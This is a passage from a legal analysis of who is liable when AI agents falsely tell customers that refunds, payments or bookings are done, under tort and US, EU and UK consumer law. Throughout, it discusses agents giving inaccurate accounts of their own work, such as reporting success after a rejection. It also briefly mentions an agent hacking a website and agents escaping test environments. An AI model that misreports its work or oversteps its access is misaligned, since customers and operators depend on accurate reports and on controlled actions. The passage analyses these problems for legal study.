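| **Negligence** | Failed to take reasonable care over what its agent told customers | Often, unless the economic loss rule bars the claim |
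| **Section 2(1), England** | Cannot prove that it reasonably believed the message | Only if the message led to a new contract with the airline |
| **Innocent misrepresentation** | Nothing beyond making the false statement | Rarely, because the message usually follows the sale |

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt* is the best-known ruling on a business chatbot's false statement. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that even passengers who had already travelled could apply for a bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The message linked to a page that said they could not.

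Moffatt booked the flights and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on the statement, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer.

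Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but could not explain why customers should check one page against another. It also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

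Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which was the C$650.88 fare difference plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

The decision binds no court. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "low-level" and thought its analysis of the problem superficial. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, points out that Rivers cited no authority for finding that this relationship created a duty. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider what difference a language model might make.

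Air Canada could have tested its chatbot's answer in advance because the answer concerned a policy. An airline can't test a message about a refund that nobody has requested yet, so a claimant would have to show that the airline was careless in letting the agent report refunds without checking the refund record. Reliance should be easier to prove than it was for Moffatt, who could have reached the correct policy with one click, because a customer can't look inside an airline's refund system.

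### Rulings since *Moffatt*

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026) found no similar US decision. Courts in Germany and China have ruled on false statements by AI, but none of the cases below involved an agent falsely claiming to have completed a transaction.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a German cosmetic clinic after its chatbot wrongly described the clinic's two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, had been trained only on accurate texts from the clinic, and had been built by another company. The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communication and that the clinic had enough control over it. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false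 answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

An airline that repairs its agent after a complaint might face the same argument. In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use later repairs to prove negligence, but can use them to show that the airline controlled the agent if the airline denies it.

The Hamm case was about misleading commercial practices, so nobody had to prove reliance or loss. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for the warning letter. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, notes that the ruling was not yet final, and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

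Later that month, a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held Google responsible for AI search summaries that wrongly linked a publisher to fraudulent business practices. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. But the publisher sued over its reputation, not because it had believed the summary.

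The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025, in a case that more closely resembles a claim by a user against a provider. Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted the campus existed and told him he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the chatbot's provider for 9,999 yuan.

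The court held that the promise was not the provider's and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The provider had warned users prominently and taken the usual technical steps to improve accuracy, and Liang had not shown any actual loss.

The court reasoned that a provider can't check every answer to unpredictable questions on every subject. That argument is much weaker when an agent reports that it completed a task such as a payment, because the provider's own software sent the payment request, or failed to, and ordinary code can check whether the bank confirmed it.

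According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks an English court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a company's website as made by or for the company. The court should judge whether the company was negligent by how it designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. But someone who merely passes on output labelled as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

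A provider might try to use that exception for its agent's reports, but it would have trouble if its servers had received the bank's refusal. No English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

### Whose state of mind counts?

To prove fraud, the customer has to show that someone knew the message was false or didn't care whether it was true. But nobody at the airline read it before the agent sent it, and courts don't treat a language model as having beliefs. The agent's log may show that the payment system rejected the refund seconds before the agent reported success. A human clerk who read that rejection and still told the customer the refund had gone through would be lying.

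An English case shows why the log may not be enough to prove fraud. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew of its structural problems, but the estate agent who recommended it to the buyer did not. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement when neither had committed fraud individually. The airline could similarly argue that its payment system recorded the refusal and its AI agent sent the message, but no person knew about both.

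The leading decision on software and state of mind is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In April 2017 a fault cut off price data to Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. A trading program run by B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, because its programmer had set an extreme default price for the program to use when it lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

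Quoine argued that the trades were void because they resulted from a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. A majority of four judges looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that they considered whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. They found that he lacked the necessary knowledge, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

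Lord Mance dissented. He would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognised the mistake at once.

*Quoine* was a contract case about whether one party knew of another's mistake, so its test does not directly apply to fraud. It also involved deterministic software, which Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines as software that always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses. B2C2's programmer chose the default price, whereas no developer at the airline chose the words "your refund has been processed" for this customer.

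But the developers did decide whether the agent could send such a message without confirmation from the payment system. Extending *Quoine* to language models would mean considering what the developers knew when they decided this, and what the airline learned while the agent was in use. If customers complained about false refund messages in March and the airline changed nothing, a court should consider those complaints when judging a message sent in April.

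Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than search for a human state of mind. Where the law would hold a person liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the people who design and run AI would have to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes demands proof of a guilty mind to protect human liberty, especially freedom of speech, and that a program has no such liberty.

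Ayres and Balkin's proposal would stop a business from lowering its duty of care by replacing a clerk with software. It fits negligence well but fraud less well. In many US states, courts can award punitive damages for fraud because the defendant was dishonest. An airline that tested its agent badly was careless rather than dishonest, and calling it a fraud would blur that difference. Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright in detail but not misrepresentation, so they do not address this problem.

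*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests a more flexible approach, using a set of factors to decide when a particular legal rule should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. The Taskforce keeps to the traditional rule. In its view, the developer or user must have intended the AI to produce the false output, or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it.

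### When a known error rate becomes recklessness

In customer-service tests, about 7% of AI agents' reports of success were false. If an airline found the same rate in its own records and sent 10,000 refund confirmations a month, it could expect about 700 of them to be false, but it would not know which ones.

The airline would say that every business knows its staff make mistakes. Its managers believed any given message was probably true, and they would point out that *Derry v Peek* protects honest but careless speakers. Before getting the official approval they needed, the directors in that case announced that their company could run steam trams. They never got full approval, but the House of Lords held that they had not committed fraud because they honestly believed what they said.

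The customer's best reply is that the agent said without qualification that the refund had been processed, which is a fact about the airline's own records. If the managers knew the agent often sent this message without checking those records, they knew it had no basis for the certainty its message implied. That would satisfy the third part of § 526, even if most of the messages turned out to be true.

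The error rate alone should therefore rarely be enough to show recklessness. The case becomes strong when the airline also knows that the agent doesn't check the record, could easily make it do so, and still lets it state outcomes as fact. No court appears to have decided the point, so the table gives the likely answer under general principles.

| What the airline knew or did | Likely result |
|---|---|
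| It tested the agent and required confirmation from the payment system, but that system sent a false confirmation | Innocent |
| It never tested whether the agent's refund messages were true | Negligent |
| It found a 7% error rate and promptly began adding a check | Probably negligent |
| It knew that the agent reported refunds without checking, and rejected a cheap fix to save money | Good argument for recklessness |
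| Its daily accounts showed that this customer's refund had failed, and a manager decided not to tell them | Strong case for fraud |

In the last row, the agent's state of mind is not a problem because a person has learned the truth. Under § 551 of the Restatement, someone in a business transaction who learns that their earlier statement was untrue or misleading must correct it, at least until the deal is complete. A business that compares its agent's messages with its accounts every night will find more false reports and have to act on them, but one that doesn't check, to avoid finding them, may look reckless.

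When customers first complain, they rarely have the company's test results, records of earlier complaints or internal discussions of whether to add a check, but they can ask for these in a US lawsuit. Many courts require a fraud claim to set out who said what and when, so a screenshot of the agent's message is the obvious place to start.

### When it stops being reasonable to believe the agent

A claimant must have relied on the statement, and the reliance must have been justified. The claim fails if the customer never read the refund message or would have spent the money anyway.

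Claimants are expected to take less care in relying on a statement when they sue for fraud than when they sue for negligence. Under §§ 540 and 541 of the Restatement, the victim of a fraudulent statement of fact need not investigate it, but can't rely on it if they know it is false or if its falsity is obvious. In a negligence claim, § 552A would bar a claimant who was careless in relying on the statement, though many states now reduce the damages instead. English courts can also reduce damages for a claimant's carelessness in a negligence claim, but not in a deceit claim. Enyo Law reports that the Taskforce thinks a court is less likely to blame a non-commercial AI user than a commercial one.

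Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that users could not yet reasonably rely on what language models told them, although this might change as the models improved. They were discussing people who ask a general model about someone's crimes and then publish the answer. A customer who asks an airline's agent about a refund is in a different position, because the airline has the record and chose the agent to report it.

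As models improve and false reports become rarer, it becomes more reasonable to believe an agent, but harder to show that the business was careless to use it. If an airline argues that everyone knows AI agents get things wrong, it also admits that it could foresee this error. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* lists facts that could matter in a claim over a chatbot's statements, including whether the chatbot was well known to hallucinate and whether users could tell that they were dealing with a chatbot.

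Many agents display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes", and a business could argue that this protects it from liability as the bank's disclaimer did in *Hedley Byrne*. In that case, an advertising agency relied on a bank's favourable report about a client, but lost its claim because the bank had given the report "without responsibility". But English courts can disregard many unreasonable or unfair disclaimers, and a general warning that AI can err is much vaguer than a refusal to take responsibility for a particular statement.

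Wong argues that a general disclaimer shouldn't remove all responsibility from a business that offers a detailed service for a fee. He suggests that if a company markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", a court might expect roughly the service of a human secretary. People expect a secretary who reports that a bill is paid to have some basis for saying so.

A customer who is told "Your refund is not complete until you get an email from our payments team" knows which message might be wrong and how to check it, which a general notice doesn't make clear. If the customer ignores that instruction, they will find it much harder to show reasonable reliance.

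Reliance can also become less reasonable over time. Suppose the agent says on 1 June that it has processed the refund, which will arrive within five working days. The customer can reasonably wait until then. If they spend the expected $600 on 20 June without looking at their account, a court may decide that they caused the overdraft themselves. For a large payment with a strict deadline, such as the manufacturer's invoice, a court might expect the payer to confirm the same day that it went through.

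Reliance also raises a problem when the claimant's own software receives the false statement. If a hotel's agent wrongly tells a traveller's assistant that a room is booked, the traveller may never see the original message. Section 533 of the Restatement covers statements that the speaker expects someone to pass on, so the traveller can still have relied on the hotel's words if the assistant repeated them accurately. If the assistant automatically cancels a backup booking and no human ever reads the message, it is less clear who has relied on it. It is sensible to treat the assistant's response as the traveller's own reliance, since the law already treats contracts made by the assistant as the traveller's.

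### The economic loss rule

Negligence law mainly protects people from injury and damage to their property. In many US states, the economic loss rule prevents people from suing in negligence for purely financial losses, the only kind that most false completion reports cause. One reason for the rule is that people in a contract can decide for themselves who bears a financial risk. Another is that one careless act can cause financial losses to an enormous number of people.

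Negligent misrepresentation is normally an exception to the economic loss rule, but the Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Liability for Economic Harm (2020) narrows that exception. Section 5 preserves the claim but excludes statements made while negotiating or performing a contract between the parties. Section 3 also excludes other negligence claims over the negotiation or performance of such a contract. States do not have to follow either section.

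| Claimant and defendant | Is there a contract between them? | Can the claimant sue for negligent misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sues the airline over the refund message | Yes | Often barred, so the customer should rely on the contract |
| The manufacturer sues its assistant's provider | Usually, under the terms of use | Often barred |
| The supplier sues the manufacturer over the email saying it has paid | Yes | Often barred, but the supplier can still claim the price |
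| The supplier sues the assistant's provider over the same email | No | Not barred by the contract, but the supplier must show that the provider meant to inform people like it |
| The traveller sues a hotel whose agent confirmed a room without forming a contract | No | Possibly, though the hotel may say that the parties were negotiating |

For many users, therefore, the rule blocks the claim against the company best placed to prevent the false report, and they have to rely on a contract that the same company wrote.

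States apply the rule very differently. The Florida Supreme Court confined it to product liability in *Tiara Condominium Association v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013). Illinois has an exception for companies in the business of supplying information to guide others in their business dealings. The manufacturer could argue that its assistant's provider fits this description because reporting results is part of the service. The provider would reply that it sells a tool for making payments, and that the reports are incidental.

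The economic loss rule often does not bar fraud claims. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier delivered helicopter parts with certificates falsely stating that it had made them to the agreed specification, when it had changed the manufacturing process. The California Supreme Court allowed the buyer's fraud claim even though its losses were purely financial, because providing a false certificate was a separate wrong from delivering the wrong parts.

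A false completion report is similar, since it certifies that a contract has been performed when it has not. But the court called its ruling narrow and stressed that the false certificates had exposed the buyer to liability if a helicopter crashed. A claimant who lost only a late fee may not be able to rely on the ruling, and even if they could, they would still have to prove that someone was dishonest or reckless.

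Moffatt might have had more difficulty in the United States. Moffatt had a contract with the airline, so the economic loss rule could have been an obstacle to the bereavement claim. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims about an airline's prices or services, although it lets passengers enforce the airline's own promises.

English law is more favourable to claimants who already have a contract. As Wong notes, someone who gives advice or information under a contract can owe a parallel duty of care in tort. The user of a paid assistant could therefore sue its provider for negligence as well as breach of contract, subject to any valid limit in the terms.

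## Consumer protection law

Suppose an online shop's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that it has issued a $600 refund, and the customer pays a $35 overdraft fee as a result. To claim the $35 in tort, the customer would have to prove carelessness or dishonesty, and the economic loss rule might block a negligence claim because the customer had a contract with the shop. Under consumer protection statutes, the customer often has to show only that the message was misleading and mattered to them. Public authorities can also enforce these statutes when each customer has lost too little to sue.

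### The US test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money.

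"Your refund has been issued" meets this test fairly easily. A reasonable customer believes what a shop says about its own payments, and the message may stop them from complaining or disputing the charge with their card issuer. A notice elsewhere on the page that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't help the shop much, because the FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a clear false statement.

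A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This could cover a shop that knows its agent reports refunds as complete without checking and does nothing about it. Small losses to many customers can add up to a substantial injury.

Section 5 does not give the FTC power over banks or airlines. Financial regulators enforce a similar ban against banks, and the Department of Transportation enforces one against airlines.

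### Cases about AI that did not work as advertised

US authorities have mostly gone after what companies claimed about their AI, rather than what the AI itself told customers.

- **DoNotPay** sold a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, never tested whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in 2025.
- **Workado** advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing.
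- **Pieces Technologies** told hospitals that its AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. The Texas attorney general alleged in 2024 that this figure was probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. The settlement required the company to be clearer about its products' accuracy.

A provider takes the same risk if it advertises that an assistant pays bills "reliably" without measuring how often it succeeds. Someone who believed the advertisement can complain about both the advertisement and the false completion report, and the advertisement may be easier to prove because everyone saw the same words.

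The FTC has narrowed its approach to companies that supply AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC concluded that its complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know users would break the law with it. That reasoning shouldn't protect the provider of an agent that falsely reports a task as complete, because the agent misleads the provider's own customer, whereas Rytr's users might have deceived other people.

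An FTC proposal from July 2026 could help consumers indirectly. According to *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026), the draft policy statement assumes that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible from AI because companies market it as helpful. Companies that steer its answers towards other goals without saying so would therefore probably be deceiving them. If that assumption holds, consumers can surely also expect an agent to report accurately on its own work. But the draft is about deliberate steering, so it may not cover false completion reports, which are usually mistakes.

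EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that accuracy in a language model technically means matching patterns in its training text, which isn't the same as being right about the world. EFF also calls the FTC's test of consumer expectations ill-defined. The objection about accuracy is much weaker for refunds, because the shop's payment record shows whether the agent's message was true.

### The FTC chairman on blaming agents

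At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, a questioner asked FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they had desires and could "break loose". He said the logs in many such incidents showed that the agents had done what people told them to. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

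Comparing an AI agent to a tool works well against a shop that blames its refund agent, since the shop chose the tool and put it in front of customers. The comparison works less well when a consumer's own assistant falsely reports a payment, because the consumer could be the one using the tool, and because the assistant did not do what it was told. In that case, the assistant's seller is better compared to the seller of a fuel gauge that shows full when the tank is empty.

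Ferguson's record suggests he might accept this. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that Ferguson opposed the original Rytr case but supported the one against DoNotPay, which had made claims about its own product. Brinsa also stresses that the Austin remarks are not law.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied in order to satisfy the FTC. For false completion reports, the log should also record the reply from the bank or shop. Five days after Ferguson spoke, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers. The inquiry reportedly focuses on safety controls, consumer data and agents that escaped their test environments, so it may not cover false completion reports.

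### Who can sue, and for how much

Consumers can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC can, and for decades it used section 13(b) of the Act to win refunds in court. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) only allows injunctions, and the FTC has since had more trouble getting consumers' money back. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026) lists a bipartisan push to restore the refund power as a development to watch.

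The FTC can still seek refunds if a company breaks one of its specific rules. One such rule requires a seller that cancels an unshipped internet order to refund the buyer promptly. A seller whose AI agent wrongly says it made that refund may therefore owe penalties as well as the refund.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. California's can ask for up to $2,500 per violation. If an agent sent 700 false refund messages in a month and a court counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million.

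Nearly every state also lets consumers sue for themselves. The table shows what the shop's customer might recover for the $35 fee, assuming the shop has since paid the $600.

| State | Basic award | If the shop knew the message was false |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $50, the statutory minimum | Up to $105 |
| Massachusetts | $35 | $70 to $105 |
| New Jersey | $105, because damages are automatically tripled | $105 |
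| Texas | $35 | Up to $105 |
| California | $35 | $35, and possibly punitive damages |

These sums wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time, but all five statutes allow a consumer who wins to recover legal fees. Customers who received the same false message may also be able to bring a class action.

California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act comes closest to describing a false completion report. It bans telling a customer that the seller has supplied something as promised when it has not. The Act applies to transactions meant to result in a sale or lease, so a shop might argue that it doesn't cover a false refund message sent after the sale is over. A hotel whose agent falsely confirms a holiday booking would find that argument harder to make.

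States differ on whether customers must prove that they relied on the false statement. New York doesn't require this, but the deception must have caused the loss. Texas requires it for claims over many kinds of false statement. A customer who never read the refund message would struggle to recover in either state, because the message can't have caused the overdraft.

A federal effort to override state AI laws is unlikely to affect these claims much. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC's July proposal targets companies that alter AI outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's. A ban on false refund messages doesn't require anyone to distort an output. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes using a policy statement to displace state laws, cites a 1991 decision by a federal court in Texas for the point that the FTC Act has long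 worked alongside state laws on deception.

### EU law in force

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans businesses from making misleading statements to consumers. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, the directive covers conduct "before, during and after a transaction" and applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, even from abroad. It therefore applies to a US shop that sells to customers in France, even if the shop runs its refund agent from Texas.

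Under Article 6, a false statement is misleading if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. These decisions include whether to exercise a contractual right, and a decision not to act also counts. A customer who stops asking for a refund because they think it has arrived has made such a decision.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the directive especially useful here. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. As a result, he timed his cancellation badly and faced an extra charge of about €18. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the mistake was unintentional and affected only one person. It also held that it was irrelevant that the customer could have found the correct date himself.

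The other ruling, *CHS Tour Services* (2013), concerned a travel agency that advertised hotels as available only through it. The agency had checked this and the hotels had guaranteed it by contract, but they broke their promises. The court held that a false and misleading statement is unfair even if the trader took all the care expected of a professional. A shop whose payment system sent its AI agent a false confirmation would therefore have a defence to negligence in the US but not to a claim of unfair practice in the EU.

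Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation. National law sets the conditions, so the rules on fault or proof may differ between, for example, Germany and Spain.

Regulators have started to apply these rules to AI errors. In 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to improve its warnings. Warnings may be reasonable for a chatbot that answers general questions, but they are less suitable for an agent that reports refunds, because they leave the customer to check something the shop already knows.

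Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer did not negotiate doesn't bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at their expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business fails to perform, and those that limit the business's duty to honour commitments made by its agents. The drafters had human agents in mind, but a clause stating that nothing a business's chat agent writes is binding could be challenged on the same ground.

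### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. It would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every EU country, and it keeps the existing ban on misleading actions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

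Article 26 of the proposal covers how freely an AI agent may make contracts for a consumer, when the consumer has to confirm, and conflicts of interest. These rules mainly address the risk that an agent buys something the consumer doesn't want or favours a seller that pays the agent's provider.

A consumer who received a false completion report would probably do better to rely on the proposal's general rules. The ban on misleading actions would apply as it does now. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This would help someone whose paid assistant falsely reports a booking, because the report may lead them to keep paying for the assistant.

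Article 10 might also help. It would ban online interfaces designed or operated in a way likely to deceive consumers. An agent's chat window is arguably an interface, and a provider that lets it display "booked" without confirmation from the hotel has arguably designed it to mislead. But the Commission was mainly thinking of manipulative screens, such as those that hide the cancel button, so a court might not apply the article to an agent's false confirmation.

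Penalties would also rise. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU. Any breach of the new digital rules would count as unfair even without proof that it affected a consumer's decision.

### What rules for agents should contain

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, has made the most detailed case for EU rules on agents. In August 2025, he warned that the Digital Fairness Act would leave consumers exposed unless it explicitly covered agents, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes his proposal for standard software interfaces for purchases, cancellations and withdrawals, with built-in confirmation.

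In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Busch writes that EU consumer law assumes a human reads the terms and presses the button. He adds that existing rules give little guidance on how consumers, providers and traders should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong product. He wants legislators to settle whether contracts made by agents are valid, build consumer rights into the technical protocols that agents use, and adjust the rules to how independently an agent acts.

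Of these ideas, building rights into protocols is the most promising for false completion reports. A protocol could require the shop to send its receipt straight to the consumer. Google's AP2 does not do this in its sample purchase. Adjusting the rules to how independently the agent acts would help less, because someone who approves every step of a hotel booking can't see whether the hotel recorded it any better than someone who left the whole task to the agent.

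Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission's proposal still leaves consumers too much of the work of protecting themselves. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer group, wanted explicit consent for automated contracts because people often don't realise that they have made one. Someone misled by a false completion report has the opposite problem, because they think they have a contract when they don't. Another consent screen might only make them more confident.

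Ferguson would instead try existing laws before writing new ones. That seems right for a merchant's agent, because a false refund message already breaks the law in the US and the EU. The case for a specific rule is stronger for consumers' own assistants, where it is less clear what the provider owes. Such a rule could simply bar an agent from reporting a transaction as complete without confirmation from whoever keeps the authoritative record.

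### UK law

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK's version of the EU directive in April 2025. It bans misleading actions on similar terms, including those that affect what a consumer does after buying. The CMA no longer has to go to court to enforce these rules. It can decide itself that a business has broken them, order the business to compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

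Under the CMA's 2026 guidance, businesses are responsible for their AI agents, so a shop can't expect to avoid a fine by blaming the company that built its refund agent.

A consumer's own claim for misleading conduct is narrower because it generally requires that the misleading action was a significant factor in their decision to make a contract or a payment. A false refund message usually isn't a significant factor in such a decision. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 may be more useful because it adds terms to contracts for services.

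Suppose someone pays for a travel assistant, which wrongly reports that it has bought a £40 train ticket for a family visit. By the time they discover the mistake, the ticket costs £110. They could bring a claim for the extra £70 under either of two sections:

- **Section 49** requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. The customer has to show that the provider fell short, for instance by letting the assistant report purchases without checking for a ticket number.
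- **Section 50** turns some of what a trader tells a consumer about a service into terms of the contract. It covers statements that the consumer takes into account when deciding to make the contract, or when making a later decision about the service.

Section 50 could make the provider liable for the false report without proof of carelessness. The customer would argue that "your ticket is booked" was a statement about the service, and that they relied on it when they decided not to ask the assistant to try again. The provider might reply that the assistant's message wasn't a statement by the company, or that section 50 was meant for promises about a service and not progress reports. No court appears to have decided either point.

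Under section 50, a trader's statement is subject to any qualification the trader made on the same occasion. A message such as "Booked, but check for an email from the train company" might therefore protect the provider where a general warning in its terms of use would not. Section 57 prevents a provider from excluding its duty of reasonable care and skill or limiting its liability to less than the price of the service, and a higher limit must still be fair.

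The provider could also argue that it supplied digital content, such as an app, rather than a service. Different sections of the Act would then apply, including one that requires the content to be of satisfactory quality.

### People these laws leave out

Consumer law may not protect any of the three parties in the report's main examples. The manufacturer is a business, the traveller is going to a trade fair, and the designer's tax return covers income from self-employment.

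| Person | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer waiting for a refund | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Traveller going to a trade fair | Depends on the state | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Self-employed designer filing a tax return | Depends on the state | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Manufacturer paying an invoice | Protected in some states | Not protected | Not protected |

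EU law protects individuals acting outside their trade or profession, and UK law protects those acting wholly or mainly outside it. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers purchases for personal, family or household purposes. A family on holiday would qualify in all three places, even if it booked the same room through the same agent as the trade-fair traveller.

Some US states give businesses more protection. Massachusetts lets one business sue another for deceptive conduct that occurred mainly in the state. The Texas statute covers businesses with assets of less than $25 million, with exceptions for large contracts. A small manufacturer in Texas could therefore sue its assistant's provider for the $5,420 it lost over the unpaid invoice, and might recover up to three times that if the provider knew the assistant's report was false.

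The FTC also protects small businesses in practice. In 2025 accessiBe, whose customers were website owners, agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. In the UK, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 gives business customers a similar right to reasonable care and skill, though providers can limit it more easily.

### One honest mistake

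A regulator is unlikely to act on a single false report, even if the law allows it. Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote in the notes to a speech that an agency should consider whether a proposed action will create "real world benefits". FTC Chairman Ferguson told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the FTC should not become a general AI regulator (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). Two hundred complaints about the same refund agent are much more likely to get the agency's attention than one, so even a small loss is worth reporting.

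Some statutes also give an honest business a defence. Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a business owes no damages if it proves that it made a genuine error despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, and then corrects the problem. This defence would have a good chance of succeeding for a shop that checked its agent's refund messages against its payment records and promptly paid any customer who had been wrongly told that a refund went through. Without such checks, the shop would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

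In Massachusetts, a customer usually has to send a written demand 30 days before suing. If the shop makes a reasonable written offer in that time and the customer rejects it, the court can limit the award to what the shop offered. The demand letter may be enough to recover a $35 overdraft fee without a lawsuit.

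## Claims against the provider, and contracts that settle the loss in advance

A user whose AI agent misreported a task can usually sue only the agent's provider. The manufacturer's bank never received a payment order, and the traveller's hotel never confirmed a room. If the economic loss rule blocks a negligence claim, the user must rely on a duty arising from the contract or from the relationship with the provider. Agency law would impose such a duty if the provider counted as the user's legal agent.

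### The duties of a human agent

If the manufacturer had used a freelance bookkeeper instead of an AI assistant, § 8.08 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law would require the bookkeeper to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Section 8.11 would require a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the bookkeeper knew or should have known, if the manufacturer would want them or they were material to the work. A rejected payment is plainly such a fact, and failing to read the bank's reply would be no excuse because the bookkeeper should have known what it said.

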